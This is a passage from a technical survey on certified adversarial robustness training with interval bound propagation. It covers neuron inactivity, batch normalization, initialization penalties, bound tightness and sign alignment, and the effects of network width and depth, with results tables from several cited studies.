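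In an early version of their experiments, plain IBP training left 98.8% of the neurons in CNN7's fully connected hidden layer inactive at the end of warm-up. Only 0.75%, or about 4 of the 512, were active for an average image. These figures describe the box around each image, so a neuron that is inactive for one image may still be active for another. But a neuron that is inactive for nearly all images is effectively missing from the network. ReLU's slope is zero for negative inputs, so a neuron receives no gradient from images for which it is inactive and has difficulty recovering.

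Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, also observed that most neurons die during IBP training and suspected that this limits what the network can represent. They replaced ReLU with a ramp function with learnable parameters, which allows more varied neuron states. Networks with this function reached the best verified robustness at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

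A comparison with CROWN-IBP supports the explanation. During warm-up, CROWN-IBP bounds the network with linear functions, and these bounds are exact for both active and inactive neurons. Shi and colleagues found that about 19% of neurons were active in a CROWN-IBP network without any special penalty. Their initialization and penalties also did not significantly improve CROWN-IBP, as one would expect if both problems are milder with that method.

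Extra channels in a larger network add capacity only if they stay active, but training can lower the IBP loss by switching them off.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts a channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. In IBP training, the mean and standard deviation come from the unperturbed images. The lower and upper bounds go through the same calculation, so the interval's width is divided by the standard deviation and multiplied by the learned scale.

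Subtracting the mean pulls neurons back toward zero, so fewer of them end up far on the inactive side.

Shi and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with mean subtraction, division by the standard deviation, both, or neither, to separate the effects of the two steps. The last row shows the full method.

| Subtract mean | Divide by standard deviation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Verified error |
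|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.4% | 90.6% | 69.91% |
| Yes | No | 13.5% | 84.7% | 68.07% |
| No | Yes | 16.9% | 80.4% | 67.78% |
| Yes | Yes | 21.3% | 75.9% | 65.58% |

Verified error falls as the share of active neurons rises. This doesn't prove that the extra active neurons cause the improvement, because batch normalization also helps ordinary training. Shi and colleagues only conjecture why dividing by the standard deviation activates more neurons. They suggest that it may make optimization easier, so that training relies less on switching neurons off.

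Batch normalization also complicates the case for IBP initialization. If all weights in a layer become ten times smaller, so do its intervals and the standard deviation of its outputs, and batch normalization cancels the change when it divides by that standard deviation. A network with full batch normalization therefore has almost the same hidden boxes at the first training step whether its weights follow the Xavier or the IBP scale.

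A difference does appear once training starts. Shi and colleagues compared the average interval in the last layer with the average input interval during the first four epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. In the first epoch, the last-layer intervals were about 12 million times as wide as the input intervals without IBP initialization and about 100,000 times as wide with it. By the fourth epoch, the factors were about 150,000 and 76,000. A likely reason is the optimizer, Adam, whose first steps change each weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.0005. That is more than six times the typical IBP weight in the first fully connected layer, so training quickly replaces the random weights there. Xavier weights are much larger, so steps of the same size change them proportionally less.

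Even with IBP initialization, box size doesn't stay constant in the version of CNN7 that researchers now use. The advantage of this initialization is largest in the first few epochs.

Small errors in handling batch statistics can also interfere with training. *CTBENCH* identifies two in published code. Some programs split a batch into parts to save memory and normalized each part separately. Others used long-run averages when attacking the network but the current batch's statistics when computing the ordinary loss, so the two calculations used slightly different networks. The benchmark's code sets the statistics once for each full batch.

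### Penalties and the ε schedule during warm-up

Training can undo a good initialization early in warm-up, when ε is zero or very small and the loss depends little on the size of the boxes. Shi and colleagues therefore add two penalties during warm-up.

The first limits box size. With Δ₀ as the average width of the input intervals, Δᵢ as the average width in layer i, and m as the number of hidden layers, it is

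(1/(tm)) · Σ max(0, t − Δ₀/Δᵢ),

where t is a tolerance, set to 0.5. A layer adds to the penalty only if its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as those of the input.

Without full batch normalization, training can satisfy this penalty by shrinking everything in the network. The intervals become narrow, but their centres also become almost identical, and the signal vanishes. Shi and colleagues observed this in their experiments and had to add another penalty to keep the centres spread out. Full batch normalization makes that penalty unnecessary because it restores the signal's scale after each layer.

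The other penalty balances active and inactive neurons. For each layer, it divides the sum of the active neurons' interval centres by the absolute value of the sum for the inactive neurons. It calculates a similar ratio from the squared distances between the centres and the layer's mean. The penalty applies when either ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. It balances the two groups' contributions rather than their sizes, so a few strongly active neurons can offset many weakly inactive ones. This helps explain why about 76% of the neurons could remain inactive in the full method.

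Both penalties have the weight λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target), which falls to zero as ε reaches its target, leaving only the IBP loss. On CIFAR-10, λ₀ = 0.5 gave a verified error of 65.58%, and values from 0.1 to 2 gave between 65.42% and 66.91%, so the choice of λ₀ matters only moderately.

Training on CIFAR-10 lasts 160 epochs. The perturbation radius ε is 0 for the first epoch, rises over the next 80 and then stays at the target. The rise is exponential for the first 20 of those epochs and linear afterwards, so the perturbations stay small while the network is least stable. The learning rate drops by a factor of five at epoch 120 and again at epoch 140.

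Shi and colleagues' best 160-epoch run reached a verified error of 65.03%. The best previous result, 66.62% with CROWN-IBP, took 2,000 epochs, including 900 of warm-up. The penalties added about 9% to CNN7's training time. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes the 160-epoch schedule as widely adopted in certified training, and *CTBENCH* applies IBP initialization to all of its certified methods.

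### How much each remedy contributes

The table shows CNN7's verified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 after 160 epochs, with different amounts of batch normalization.

| Batch normalization | Xavier initialization, no penalties | IBP initialization and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.43% | 69.91% |
| After convolutions only | 68.83% | 67.11% |
| After every hidden layer | 67.01% | 65.58% |

Together, the changes lower verified error by 3.85 percentage points. Full batch normalization alone accounts for 2.42 points, and the initialization and penalties add another 1.43. Without any batch normalization, the initialization and penalties bring no benefit. The middle row is less certain because each of its figures comes from a single run and the right-hand figure includes the extra penalty on the spread of the centres.

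IBP initialization alone may not lower the final error. Shi and colleagues explain that its weak signal can harm the start of warm-up, when ε is small and certified training resembles ordinary training. The penalties and batch normalization are needed to offset this. But a larger initial scale is worse. With full batch normalization and no penalties, Kaiming initialization gave a verified error of 68.07%, compared with 67.01% for Xavier.

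With full batch normalization, the initialization and penalties also raised natural accuracy (accuracy on ordinary images) from 46.20% to 48.28%, so tighter control of the intervals did not reduce it.

The length of training still matters more than the initialization and penalties. In single runs with all the remedies, verified error was 69.57% with ten epochs of rising ε, 68.39% with twenty and 65.03% with eighty. The first two runs lasted 70 epochs each and the third lasted 160, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of warm-up from that of longer training. But it does show that better initialization can't replace a gradual increase in ε. Plain IBP with full batch normalization reached 66.86% on the longest schedule, which is lower than the full method's error on either shorter schedule.

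### Deeper networks

If exploding bounds were the main obstacle to depth, these remedies should help most in networks where the explosion is worst. Shi and colleagues tested this in an appendix on TinyImageNet with ResNeXt, whose shortcut connections add a block's input to its output. ResNeXt's bounds explode more severely than CNN7's under standard initialization. IBP initialization lowered its verified error on the training images, especially in early epochs.

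This supports the view that initialization matters more when bounds grow faster, but the experiment doesn't vary depth within one design. It also measures progress during training, and a faster start may not lead to a better final network. In the main comparison, CNN7 still did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the residual networks that received the same remedies.

Mao and colleagues tested depth more directly by training networks with 3 to 13 layers using the same initialization, warm-up penalties and type of schedule. Accuracy still fell beyond seven layers, while extra width continued to bring small gains. Standard initialization or a lack of warm-up therefore can't explain why greater depth fails to help.

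## How interval training tightens the bounds and what that costs in accuracy

Training on the IBP loss removes most of a network's initial looseness. On variants of CNN7 for CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 10⁻⁶ or less before training and roughly 0.7 to 0.8 after IBP training at ε = 2/255. Rescaling a layer's weights leaves tightness unchanged, so training has to change the weights relative to one another, and their signs matter most. These changes restrict what the network can compute, and networks with tighter bounds tend to classify ordinary images less accurately.

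### When interval bounds are exact

A two-layer linear network is propagation invariant, meaning that its IBP bounds are exact for every input box, if and only if all nonzero paths between each input-output pair have the same sign. This sign can differ between pairs. If paths within a pair have opposite signs, they cancel in the optimal radius but not in the IBP radius.

Networks without negative weights meet this condition, but they are known to perform poorly. Mao and colleagues derived the condition to find out whether exact bounds require non-negative weights. They found that some networks with negative weights can also have exact bounds, but these networks are nearly as restricted.

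### How few signs remain free

The restriction shows up in any block of two inputs and two outputs. Suppose all the weights involved are nonzero and the network is propagation invariant. Each path product then has the same sign as the overall weight between its two ends. For any hidden neuron k, the four path products in the block multiply to

(bᵢₖ bᵢ′ₖ aₖⱼ aₖⱼ′)²,

where aₖⱼ is the weight from input j to neuron k, bᵢₖ is the weight from neuron k to output i, and j′ and i′ are the block's other input and output. This product is positive because it is a square. The four overall weights must therefore also have a positive product, so an even number of them are negative.

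On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues give the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4) as an example that breaks this rule. Two layers can produce this matrix if the first computes the sum and the difference of the inputs and the second has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −3.5). For inputs of radius 1, the optimal output radii are 3 and 7, but IBP computes 4 and 8. No other choice of nonzero weights makes both bounds exact.

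The requirement of nonzero weights matters, and the latest revision of the paper states it explicitly. If the first layer copies each input to its own hidden neuron, only one nonzero path joins each input to each output, so nothing can cancel and IBP gets the exact radii 3 and 7 for the same matrix. This solution needs at least as many hidden neurons as inputs.

If all weights are nonzero, the rule for 2 × 2 blocks determines most of the signs in a large matrix. Each entry outside the first row and first column forms a 2 × 2 block with three entries from that row and column, so those three signs determine its sign. Only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d matrix can therefore be chosen freely, which is 19 of 100 for d = 10 and 1,023 of 262,144 for d = 512.

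For any two outputs, therefore, either every input must move both in the same direction, or every input must move them in opposite directions. A linear classifier might need more fur to raise both the "cat" and "dog" scores, and a certain ear shape to raise one score and lower the other. It cannot do this with exact interval bounds unless some weights are zero.

More layers make the condition stricter because more paths have to agree in sign. If all weights are nonzero, every pair of adjacent layers has to satisfy the two-layer condition, regardless of the other layers. In any solution, each input, hidden neuron and output can then be assigned a sign so that the sign of every weight is the product of the signs at its two ends.

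With L layers, this leaves (L + 1)d − 1 free signs among Ld² weights. For d = 512, a two-layer network has 1,535 free signs among 524,288 weights, and a seven-layer network has 4,095 among about 1.8 million. Each extra layer adds 262,144 weights but only 512 free signs.

The sign condition is less restrictive for ReLU networks because, for small enough boxes, it applies only to paths through active neurons. Switching off a neuron removes any conflicts between its paths and others, which may also help explain why IBP training produces the inactive neurons that Shi and colleagues observed.

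### Why the IBP loss favours agreement

Suppose a linear network has two paths from an input to an output, whose weights multiply to 3 and −2. The overall weight is 1, but IBP adds the absolute values to get 5, so tightness is 0.2. If training shrinks the products to 2 and −1, the overall weight is still 1, but the IBP total falls to 3 and tightness rises to 1/3. With products of 1 and 0, tightness is 1. The network makes the same predictions in all three cases, so the ordinary loss doesn't change, but the IBP loss falls each time because the box shrinks.

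In a real network, the paths share weights. Changing a first-layer weight to remove a conflict at one output also changes the paths to every other output and may create conflicts there. Reducing the ordinary loss and shrinking the boxes can then require opposite changes to the same weight.

Mao and colleagues prove a general result about this pressure in deep linear networks. Let R(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that R(0) is the ordinary loss. The theorem gives conditions under which

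⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0,

where τ is tightness and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. The inequality means that the part of each small step that comes from using IBP bounds, rather than ordinary outputs, does not lower tightness.

The proof assumes cross-entropy loss and input values between −1 and 1. It also assumes that tightness is the same for every input-output pair, which holds only on average for random weights. Finally, the IBP box must be much more sensitive to the weights than the optimal box. For each pair, the relative gradient of the optimal weight may be at most c times that of the IBP weight. A value of c up to 1/(1 + 4M) is enough, where M is the largest optimal output radius for inputs of radius 1. This limit is 1/5 for M = 1 and 1/41 for M = 10.

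The sensitivity condition is plausible in a loose network, but it fails once all paths agree, because the two radii are then the same function of the weights. The theorem therefore helps explain why tightness rises from a low starting point, but it doesn't prove that training reaches a tightness of 1. It also doesn't cover the ordinary part of the loss, whose gradient may lower tightness. Experiments are needed to determine how far tightness rises in a ReLU network.

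### Tightness after different kinds of training

Mao and colleagues trained the three-layer CNN3 on CIFAR-10 at training radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, using IBP, the hybrid method SABR, and adversarial training with PGD. Tightness increased with the radius under both IBP and SABR, reaching 0.98 under IBP. PGD training barely changed tightness.

The increase came with a severe loss of natural accuracy. At radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), it also lowered certified accuracy. At radii of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above, the tighter bounds allowed enough extra proofs to raise certified accuracy despite the loss of natural accuracy.

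The next comparison uses a four-layer convolutional network and two more methods. COLT combines adversarial training with bounds tighter than IBP's, and uses no interval bounds. IBP-R trains on adversarial examples from a larger region and uses interval bounds only for a weak penalty on unstable neurons.

| Method | ε | Natural accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
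| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4%* | 0.009 | 60.7%* |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2%* | 0.033 | 62.0%* |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7%* | 0.057 | 26.7%* |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4%* | 0.124 | 27.9%* |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

\* Value from earlier literature.

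At both radii, methods with higher tightness have lower natural accuracy. At 2/255, certified accuracy is highest for IBP-R, which has a tightness of only 0.033, and lowest for IBP. At 8/255, it is highest for the two methods with a tightness above 0.9. COLT and IBP-R are still about 8 to 33 times as tight as PGD, so a small increase in tightness may help certification even where a large one harms it.

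The small differences in certified accuracy deserve little weight. The values from the literature come from other training runs and verification set-ups, and some of them differ between sources. For example, Müller and colleagues list COLT's certified accuracy as 60.5% and 27.5%. The ranking also depends on the network. On the standard CNN7 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 62.84% for SABR and 60.87% for IBP-R, which reverses their order in the table.

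The tightness values for PGD are also less certain than those for IBP. They apply to very small boxes, in which no neuron switches on or off. In a CNN7 trained at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that IBP bounds left 1.18% of the neurons unstable after IBP training and 65.5% after PGD training. The PGD values may therefore be inaccurate for boxes of realistic size, but they are so low that the contrast with IBP is not in doubt.

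### Where the lost accuracy goes

*CTBENCH* provides more carefully tuned results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training reached a natural accuracy of 91.27%. At 2/255, PGD training reached 88.67%, SABR 77.86% and IBP 67.49%. At 8/255, the same three methods reached 78.71%, 52.71% and 48.51%, respectively.

After IBP training, the verifier can certify almost all the images on which the network withstands attacks. At 2/255, the IBP network withstood attacks on 56.10% of the test images and the verifier certified 55.99%. At 8/255, the figures were 35.48% and 35.28%. Loose bounds can therefore account for very little of the remaining error in these networks, at least when a branch-and-bound verifier checks them. The network misclassifies nearly all the images that the verifier fails to certify, either as they are or after a small change.

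The PGD network at 2/255 withstood attacks on 72.41% of the images, 16 percentage points more than the IBP network. The verifier couldn't prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each, so the PGD network's certified accuracy was about zero. A network can therefore be robust without high tightness, and at this radius IBP training reduces actual robustness while making it easier to prove.

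At 8/255, by contrast, the PGD network withstood attacks on 35.93% of the images, almost the same share as the IBP network, and its natural accuracy was 30 points higher. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reached 42.48%. Most of the accuracy lost to IBP training at this radius is therefore on ordinary images.

Müller and colleagues measured the conflict between the two aims by comparing the direction in which each training loss would change the weights with that of the ordinary loss. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. At 2/255, the similarity was 0.56 for the IBP loss and 0.81 for the SABR loss, each measured on the network it had trained. When the ordinary loss was computed on adversarial examples, the similarities were 0.80 and 0.91. SABR's updates therefore conflict less with classification.

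### Propagating smaller boxes

In SABR, λ scales the box that IBP covers, from almost a single point near λ = 0 to the whole allowed region at λ = 1. Varying λ while keeping the network and radius fixed gives a cleaner comparison than the table of different methods.

Mao and colleagues lowered λ from 1 for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and tightness dropped sharply. Natural and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. IBP training had therefore made the bounds tighter than verification required.

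The smallest useful λ depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and checked each one on 1,000 test images with three verifiers. At λ = 1, the verifier made little difference. As λ decreased, the accuracy certified with IBP dropped quickly, even though the networks had been trained with interval bounds. With branch and bound, certified accuracy rose at first, then fell once the networks became too hard to verify. Natural accuracy and resistance to attacks kept improving as λ decreased.

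This fits the tightness measurements. After IBP training, the IBP box is already close to the optimal one, so a more precise method can tighten it only slightly. Müller and colleagues compared the losses under IBP bounds and under the more precise DeepPoly bounds, which limit each neuron's value by linear functions of earlier neurons. Switching to DeepPoly greatly lowered the worst-case loss computed for a SABR network but made no difference for an IBP network.

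Shrinking the propagated box can shrink a ReLU's output interval more than proportionally. For example, if a neuron's interval before ReLU is centred at −1 with a radius of 0.5, the whole interval is negative and ReLU turns it into zero. With a radius of 1.5 the output is [0, 0.5], and with a radius of 3 it is [0, 2], so doubling the input radius quadruples the output radius.

Neurons centred above zero have the opposite tendency, and the two kinds balance at initialization. Trained networks, however, have more inactive neurons than active ones, so the average output radius grows more than proportionally with the input radius. Müller and colleagues prove this for a single ReLU layer, assuming that every negative centre is more likely than the positive centre of the same magnitude. The effect compounds over the layers, and in practice they found the loss grew roughly exponentially with the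 size of the propagated box. A modest reduction in λ can therefore remove much of the pressure on the weights.

SABR networks also keep more neurons active than IBP networks. At 2/255, 34.3% of the neurons were active over the whole allowed region after SABR training with λ = 0.05, compared with 25.6% after IBP training. On unperturbed images, the share was 35.9% after SABR training, almost the same as the 36.5% after PGD training.

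### Box radius matters more than ε

The propagated radius, ξ = λε, is a fraction λ of the full radius ε, so a large λ with a small ε can give the same propagated radius as a small λ with a large ε. For example, λ = 0.4 at ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.1 at ε = 8/255 both give a box of radius 0.8/255.

Mao and colleagues trained CNN3 on CIFAR-10 with three values of λ and many values of ε. When they plotted tightness against ξ, the size of the box propagated through the network, the three curves nearly coincided. Tightness therefore depended mainly on ξ and much less on ε, the radius at which the network was meant to be robust. They found the same on MNIST, except at very large radii (above 0.2). For equal ξ, smaller values of ε gave slightly tighter bounds.

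The result makes sense because only the propagated box puts pressure on the absolute weights. In SABR, ε otherwise determines how far the attack can move that box from the original image. SABR can therefore train networks against perturbations of 8/255 without the full sign pressure of IBP at that radius. This does not guarantee that a verifier can prove the networks robust, and the results at the larger radius suggest that they need fairly tight bounds for that.

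STAPS gives similar results without changing λ. It combines SABR with a split network, using IBP for the first layers and an adversarial attack for the rest. When Mao and colleagues moved more ReLU layers into the part handled by the attack, tightness fell and both accuracies rose. The changes were smaller than in the λ sweep because even the version with the most IBP is equivalent to SABR, not full IBP training.

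Automated tuning also suggests that the size of the box affects the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that λ was highly important for this trade-off on every benchmark they studied. They could also control it effectively by training SABR at a larger radius than the one used for certification. For a fixed λ, this also enlarges the propagated box, but it strengthens the attack as well. For plain IBP, they obtained better trade-offs than earlier work by spending more of the training on the ordinary loss, which is another way to reduce the pressure for small boxes.

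### What sign alignment could mean for larger networks

Mao and colleagues use these results to explain why extra capacity helps so little. A larger network starts with looser bounds, so IBP training must tighten them more. More of the freedom from the extra weights is then used to align signs, which leaves less for classifying images. This effect should be stronger for depth than for width, because initial tightness falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

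This explanation is an interpretation, because the experiments measured tightness and accuracy, while the link to signs comes from the theory of linear networks. The λ sweep shows that reducing the IBP pressure lowers tightness and improves accuracy. But changing λ also changes the size of the boxes, the number of active neurons and the balance of the loss, so the sweep can't isolate how much accuracy is lost by aligning signs.

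Counting free signs doesn't favour width over depth either. In a seven-layer linear network with 512 inputs, 512 outputs, 512 neurons per hidden layer, nonzero weights and exact bounds, adding a layer brings one free sign per 512 new weights, while doubling every width brings one per about 1,340. If sign alignment explains why width helps more than depth, the reason must be how hard alignment is to reach from a random start, or the availability of solutions that use zero weights to keep paths separate. Extra width makes such solutions easier because the inputs can be routed through more hidden neurons.

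Müller and colleagues found that changing λ had a more pronounced effect in narrower networks, which fits the idea that width helps a network cope with IBP training. They attribute the difference to narrower networks being easier to over-regularize, meaning that the pressure for small boxes leaves these networks too little freedom to fit the images. If aligning signs uses up capacity, larger networks should gain more from hybrid losses that propagate small boxes than from plain IBP training.

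## What extra width and extra depth do after training

Mao and colleagues varied depth and width separately in networks trained with IBP on CIFAR-10. Networks with more than seven layers had lower certified accuracy on the training images than CNN7, while wider versions of CNN7 did slightly better. Training had made the bounds fairly tight in all of these networks, so loose bounds alone can't explain why extra depth doesn't help.

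### The depth sweep

Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers at ε = 2/255. They used plain IBP with the initialization, warm-up penalties and schedule of Shi and colleagues. They measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training set, the share of training images that interval bounds alone prove are correctly and robustly classified.

This share rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell. Tightness was high in shallow networks, dropped quickly to a minimum at seven layers and rose again in deeper ones.

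In the curves on Mao and colleagues' poster, accuracy is between roughly 40% and 60%, and tightness after training is between about 0.7 and 1. IBP training raises tightness about a hundredfold in the shallowest network and by about 18 orders of magnitude in the deepest.

### Poor fit, not poor generalization

A larger network can do worse on test images because it overfits, meaning it learns details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. It can also do worse because it fits the training images poorly. Training accuracy falls only in the second case.

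The deeper networks certified fewer training images, so they had trouble fitting the training data. IBP-certified accuracy is a suitable measure of fit because it uses the same bounds as the training loss. A stronger verifier might certify more images, but the result would then depend partly on the verifier.

The poor fit is surprising because a deeper network can, in principle, match a shallower one if the extra layers keep the resolution and the number of channels. Suppose a seven-layer network gets one more hidden convolution, which copies each channel. Its inputs have already passed through a ReLU, so none are negative, and the next ReLU leaves them unchanged. The copying weights are zeros and ones, so they leave the box unchanged too. Batch normalization can learn a scale and shift that cancel its own effect. The eight-layer network then has the same outputs and interval bounds as the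 original. A deeper network of this kind can therefore certify at least as many training images, but training doesn't find such weights.

One possible reason is that all the networks used the same training schedule, which may suit CNN7 better than a 13-layer network. The sweep also covers only one dataset, one radius and plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned networks of five, seven and nine layers separately, and other researchers have trained deeper networks with residual connections.

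### Why looser bounds don't explain the drop

Before training, IBP gives looser bounds and fewer proofs for deeper networks because it loses precision at every layer. After training, tightness falls with depth only up to seven layers and then rises, so this loss of precision does not fully explain the depth problem.

The size of the remaining gap is also evidence against this account. By the earlier estimate for linear networks, IBP certifies only three quarters of the radius at which a network is robust when tightness is 0.75, which is about the value for CNN7. The estimate is only rough for ReLU networks with ten classes, but it suggests that the 13-layer network, which is tighter, loses a smaller fraction of its radius than CNN7 does.

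Mao and colleagues interpret the rise in tightness as a sign of stronger regularization, meaning that IBP training restricts the weights more in deeper networks. A rough calculation shows why greater depth would require more restriction. If every hidden layer multiplies tightness by the same factor, an overall tightness of 0.75 requires a factor of about 0.95 for each of the 6 hidden layers in a seven-layer network, and about 0.98 for each of the 12 hidden layers in a 13-layer network. Each layer of the deeper network must therefore come closer to exact bounds to keep the overall tightness the same, which leaves fewer ways to arrange the weights.

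This reasoning explains why deeper networks need more regularization, but not why they end up tighter than CNN7. High tightness could also result from poor training, because inactive neurons tighten the bounds while reducing the network's capacity. Tightness alone can't show whether the pressure for small boxes caused the poor fit or the tightness and the poor fit share another cause.

*CTBENCH* also reports that in one setting, certified accuracy fell consistently as tightness rose across training methods, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. In other settings, networks with similar tightness had very different certified accuracies. The depth sweep therefore rules out the explanation that bounds simply keep getting looser, but it supports the regularization explanation only indirectly.

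### Widening CNN7

Mao and colleagues ran a second sweep at the same radius, with networks from half to 16 times the width of CNN7. IBP-certified accuracy on the training set rose with each increase in width, although the gains became smaller. Tightness fell gradually.

The changes are small compared with the change in network size. Sixteen times as many channels means 256 times as many weights in each convolution between hidden layers. On the poster by Mao and colleagues, training-set accuracy stays between roughly 50% and 60% over the whole sweep, and tightness stays between about 0.7 and 0.8. Networks trained in the ordinary way can fit nearly all the CIFAR-10 training images, but IBP training leaves a large share uncertified even in a very wide network, so extra width only partly solves the fitting problem.

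The width sweep results fit the regularization account better than the loose-bounds account. The widest networks had the loosest bounds but certified the most images, so their extra capacity to fit the images evidently outweighed the slight loss of precision.

### Results on test images

Mao and colleagues tested whether the gains carry over to new images by training wider versions of CNN7 with plain IBP, SABR and IBP-R. They certified the networks with a branch-and-bound verifier limited to 1,000 seconds per image. Each arrow in the table points from the standard width to the wider network.

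| Dataset and ε | Method | Width | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Change in certified accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 4× | 98.83% → 98.86% | 98.10% → 98.23% | +0.13 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 4× | 98.99% → 98.99% | 98.20% → 98.32% | +0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 4× | 97.44% → 97.66% | 93.26% → 93.35% | +0.09 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 4× | 98.82% → 98.48% | 93.38% → 93.85% | +0.47 |
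| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 2× | 67.93% → 68.06% | 55.85% → 56.18% | +0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 2× | 78.43% → 80.46% | 60.87% → 62.03% | +1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 2× | 79.24% → 79.89% | 62.84% → 63.28% | +0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 2× | 47.35% → 47.83% | 34.17% → 33.98% | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 2× | 50.78% → 51.56% | 34.12% → 34.95% | +0.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 2× | 25.33% → 25.40% | 19.46% → 19.92% | +0.46 |
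| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 2× | 28.63% → 28.97% | 21.21% → 21.36% | +0.15 |

Certified accuracy rose in ten of the eleven comparisons, with a median change of 0.33 points. The paper reports an improvement in all settings, but its table shows a drop for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That drop is only 19 of the 10,000 test images, so it is weak evidence that width does harm there. Several of the gains are just as small, so the ten gains together are better evidence of a benefit than any single row.

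Extra width also brings diminishing returns on TinyImageNet test images. Going from half width to standard width raised certified accuracy by 0.70 points with IBP and 0.67 with SABR. Doubling the width again added 0.46 points with IBP and 0.15 with SABR.

The CIFAR-10 results fit the prediction that larger networks gain more with methods that put less pressure on the boxes, but the results on MNIST and TinyImageNet are mixed. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP-R gained the most and plain IBP the least. At 8/255, SABR gained while IBP lost slightly. On MNIST, SABR gained more than IBP at 0.3, but they gained almost the same amount at 0.1. On TinyImageNet, IBP gained more than SABR.

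### Gains from width compared with gains from tuning

Mao and colleagues point out that these small gains are similar in size to those from several years of progress in training methods. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues list certified accuracies from earlier papers of 92.98% for CROWN-IBP and 93.62% for the much newer MTL-IBP, a difference of 0.64 points. Making CNN7 four times as wide raised SABR's certified accuracy by 0.47 points to 93.85%, higher than both.

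But better tuning can improve results as much without extra width. Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically for good training settings and reached 94.00% on the same task with plain IBP and the standard CNN7. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they found two standard-width networks with certified accuracies of 64.11% and 64.44%, which are 1.27 and 1.60 points above the standard-width result in the table. Doubling the width added only 0.44 points. Both networks also had higher natural accuracy than the double-width one.

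Part of this advantage may come from choosing settings on the test images, a common practice in this field that Kaulen and colleagues show inflates results. Even so, a change of a few tenths of a point could easily come from how well the settings suit each network.

At 8/255, the gains also depend on the baseline. SABR reaches 34.95% with doubled width, slightly below the 35.13% that Müller and colleagues originally reported for the standard CNN7. The wide IBP network reaches 33.98%, below the 34.97% of Shi and colleagues' best standard network. Comparing widths within one study is fairer because the training code and verifier stay the same, but the older results still show that doubling the width wasn't needed to reach these accuracies.

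### Width in other kinds of robust training

Width doesn't help every kind of robust training. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) examines TRADES, an adversarial training method, on CIFAR-10. Wider networks had worse perturbation stability, meaning that attacks changed their predictions more often. The paper links this to theory that predicts a wider network's output changes faster near a given input. Mao and colleagues note that greater width still improved natural accuracy in that study.

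The IBP loss may prevent some of this harm. Any rapid change in the output within the allowed region widens the interval bounds, so IBP training penalizes it directly, whereas adversarial training penalizes only the changes its attacks find.

*Robustness in deep learning* (2022) reaches a conclusion closer to the IBP results, but it studies how much perturbations change a network's output on average instead of in the worst case. In networks with many more weights than the training data require, width improves this average robustness, while depth helps only with certain initializations. Width and depth can therefore affect robustness differently even without interval bounds, although average robustness is a much weaker property than certified robustness.

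### A narrow fully connected network

Width has a much larger effect on a small fully connected network. Mao and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six hidden layers on MNIST, using IBP at ε = 0.1.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

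Certified accuracy rose by about 6 points with each doubling, with no sign of diminishing returns in this range. The bounds became looser, as they did in the wider versions of CNN7, but this evidently did not make these networks harder to certify, since the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 79% to 88%.

On the same dataset, with the same method and radius, quadrupling CNN7's width raised its certified accuracy by only 0.13 points. CNN7 starts at 98.10%, so it has less room to improve, but its gain was smaller even relative to that room. Quadrupling the width cut the number of uncertified images by about 7% in CNN7, compared with about 38% in the fully connected network.

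A likely reason is that the fully connected network is too narrow. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but each hidden layer has at most 400 neurons, so every layer has to compress the image. CNN7's first layer has far more neurons than the image has pixels.

### Passing a box through a bottleneck

Mao and colleagues give a theoretical reason why such compression harms IBP. Images have many pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so a network can often compress them without losing much information. Their theorem shows that this compression preserves a box much less well than a single image.

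Suppose that all the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space. A linear layer compresses each input x to k numbers, and a second linear layer expands these back to d numbers:

x̂ = UUᵀx.

Here U is a d × k matrix with orthonormal columns. If the columns span the subspace, the network reconstructs every data point perfectly (x̂ = x).

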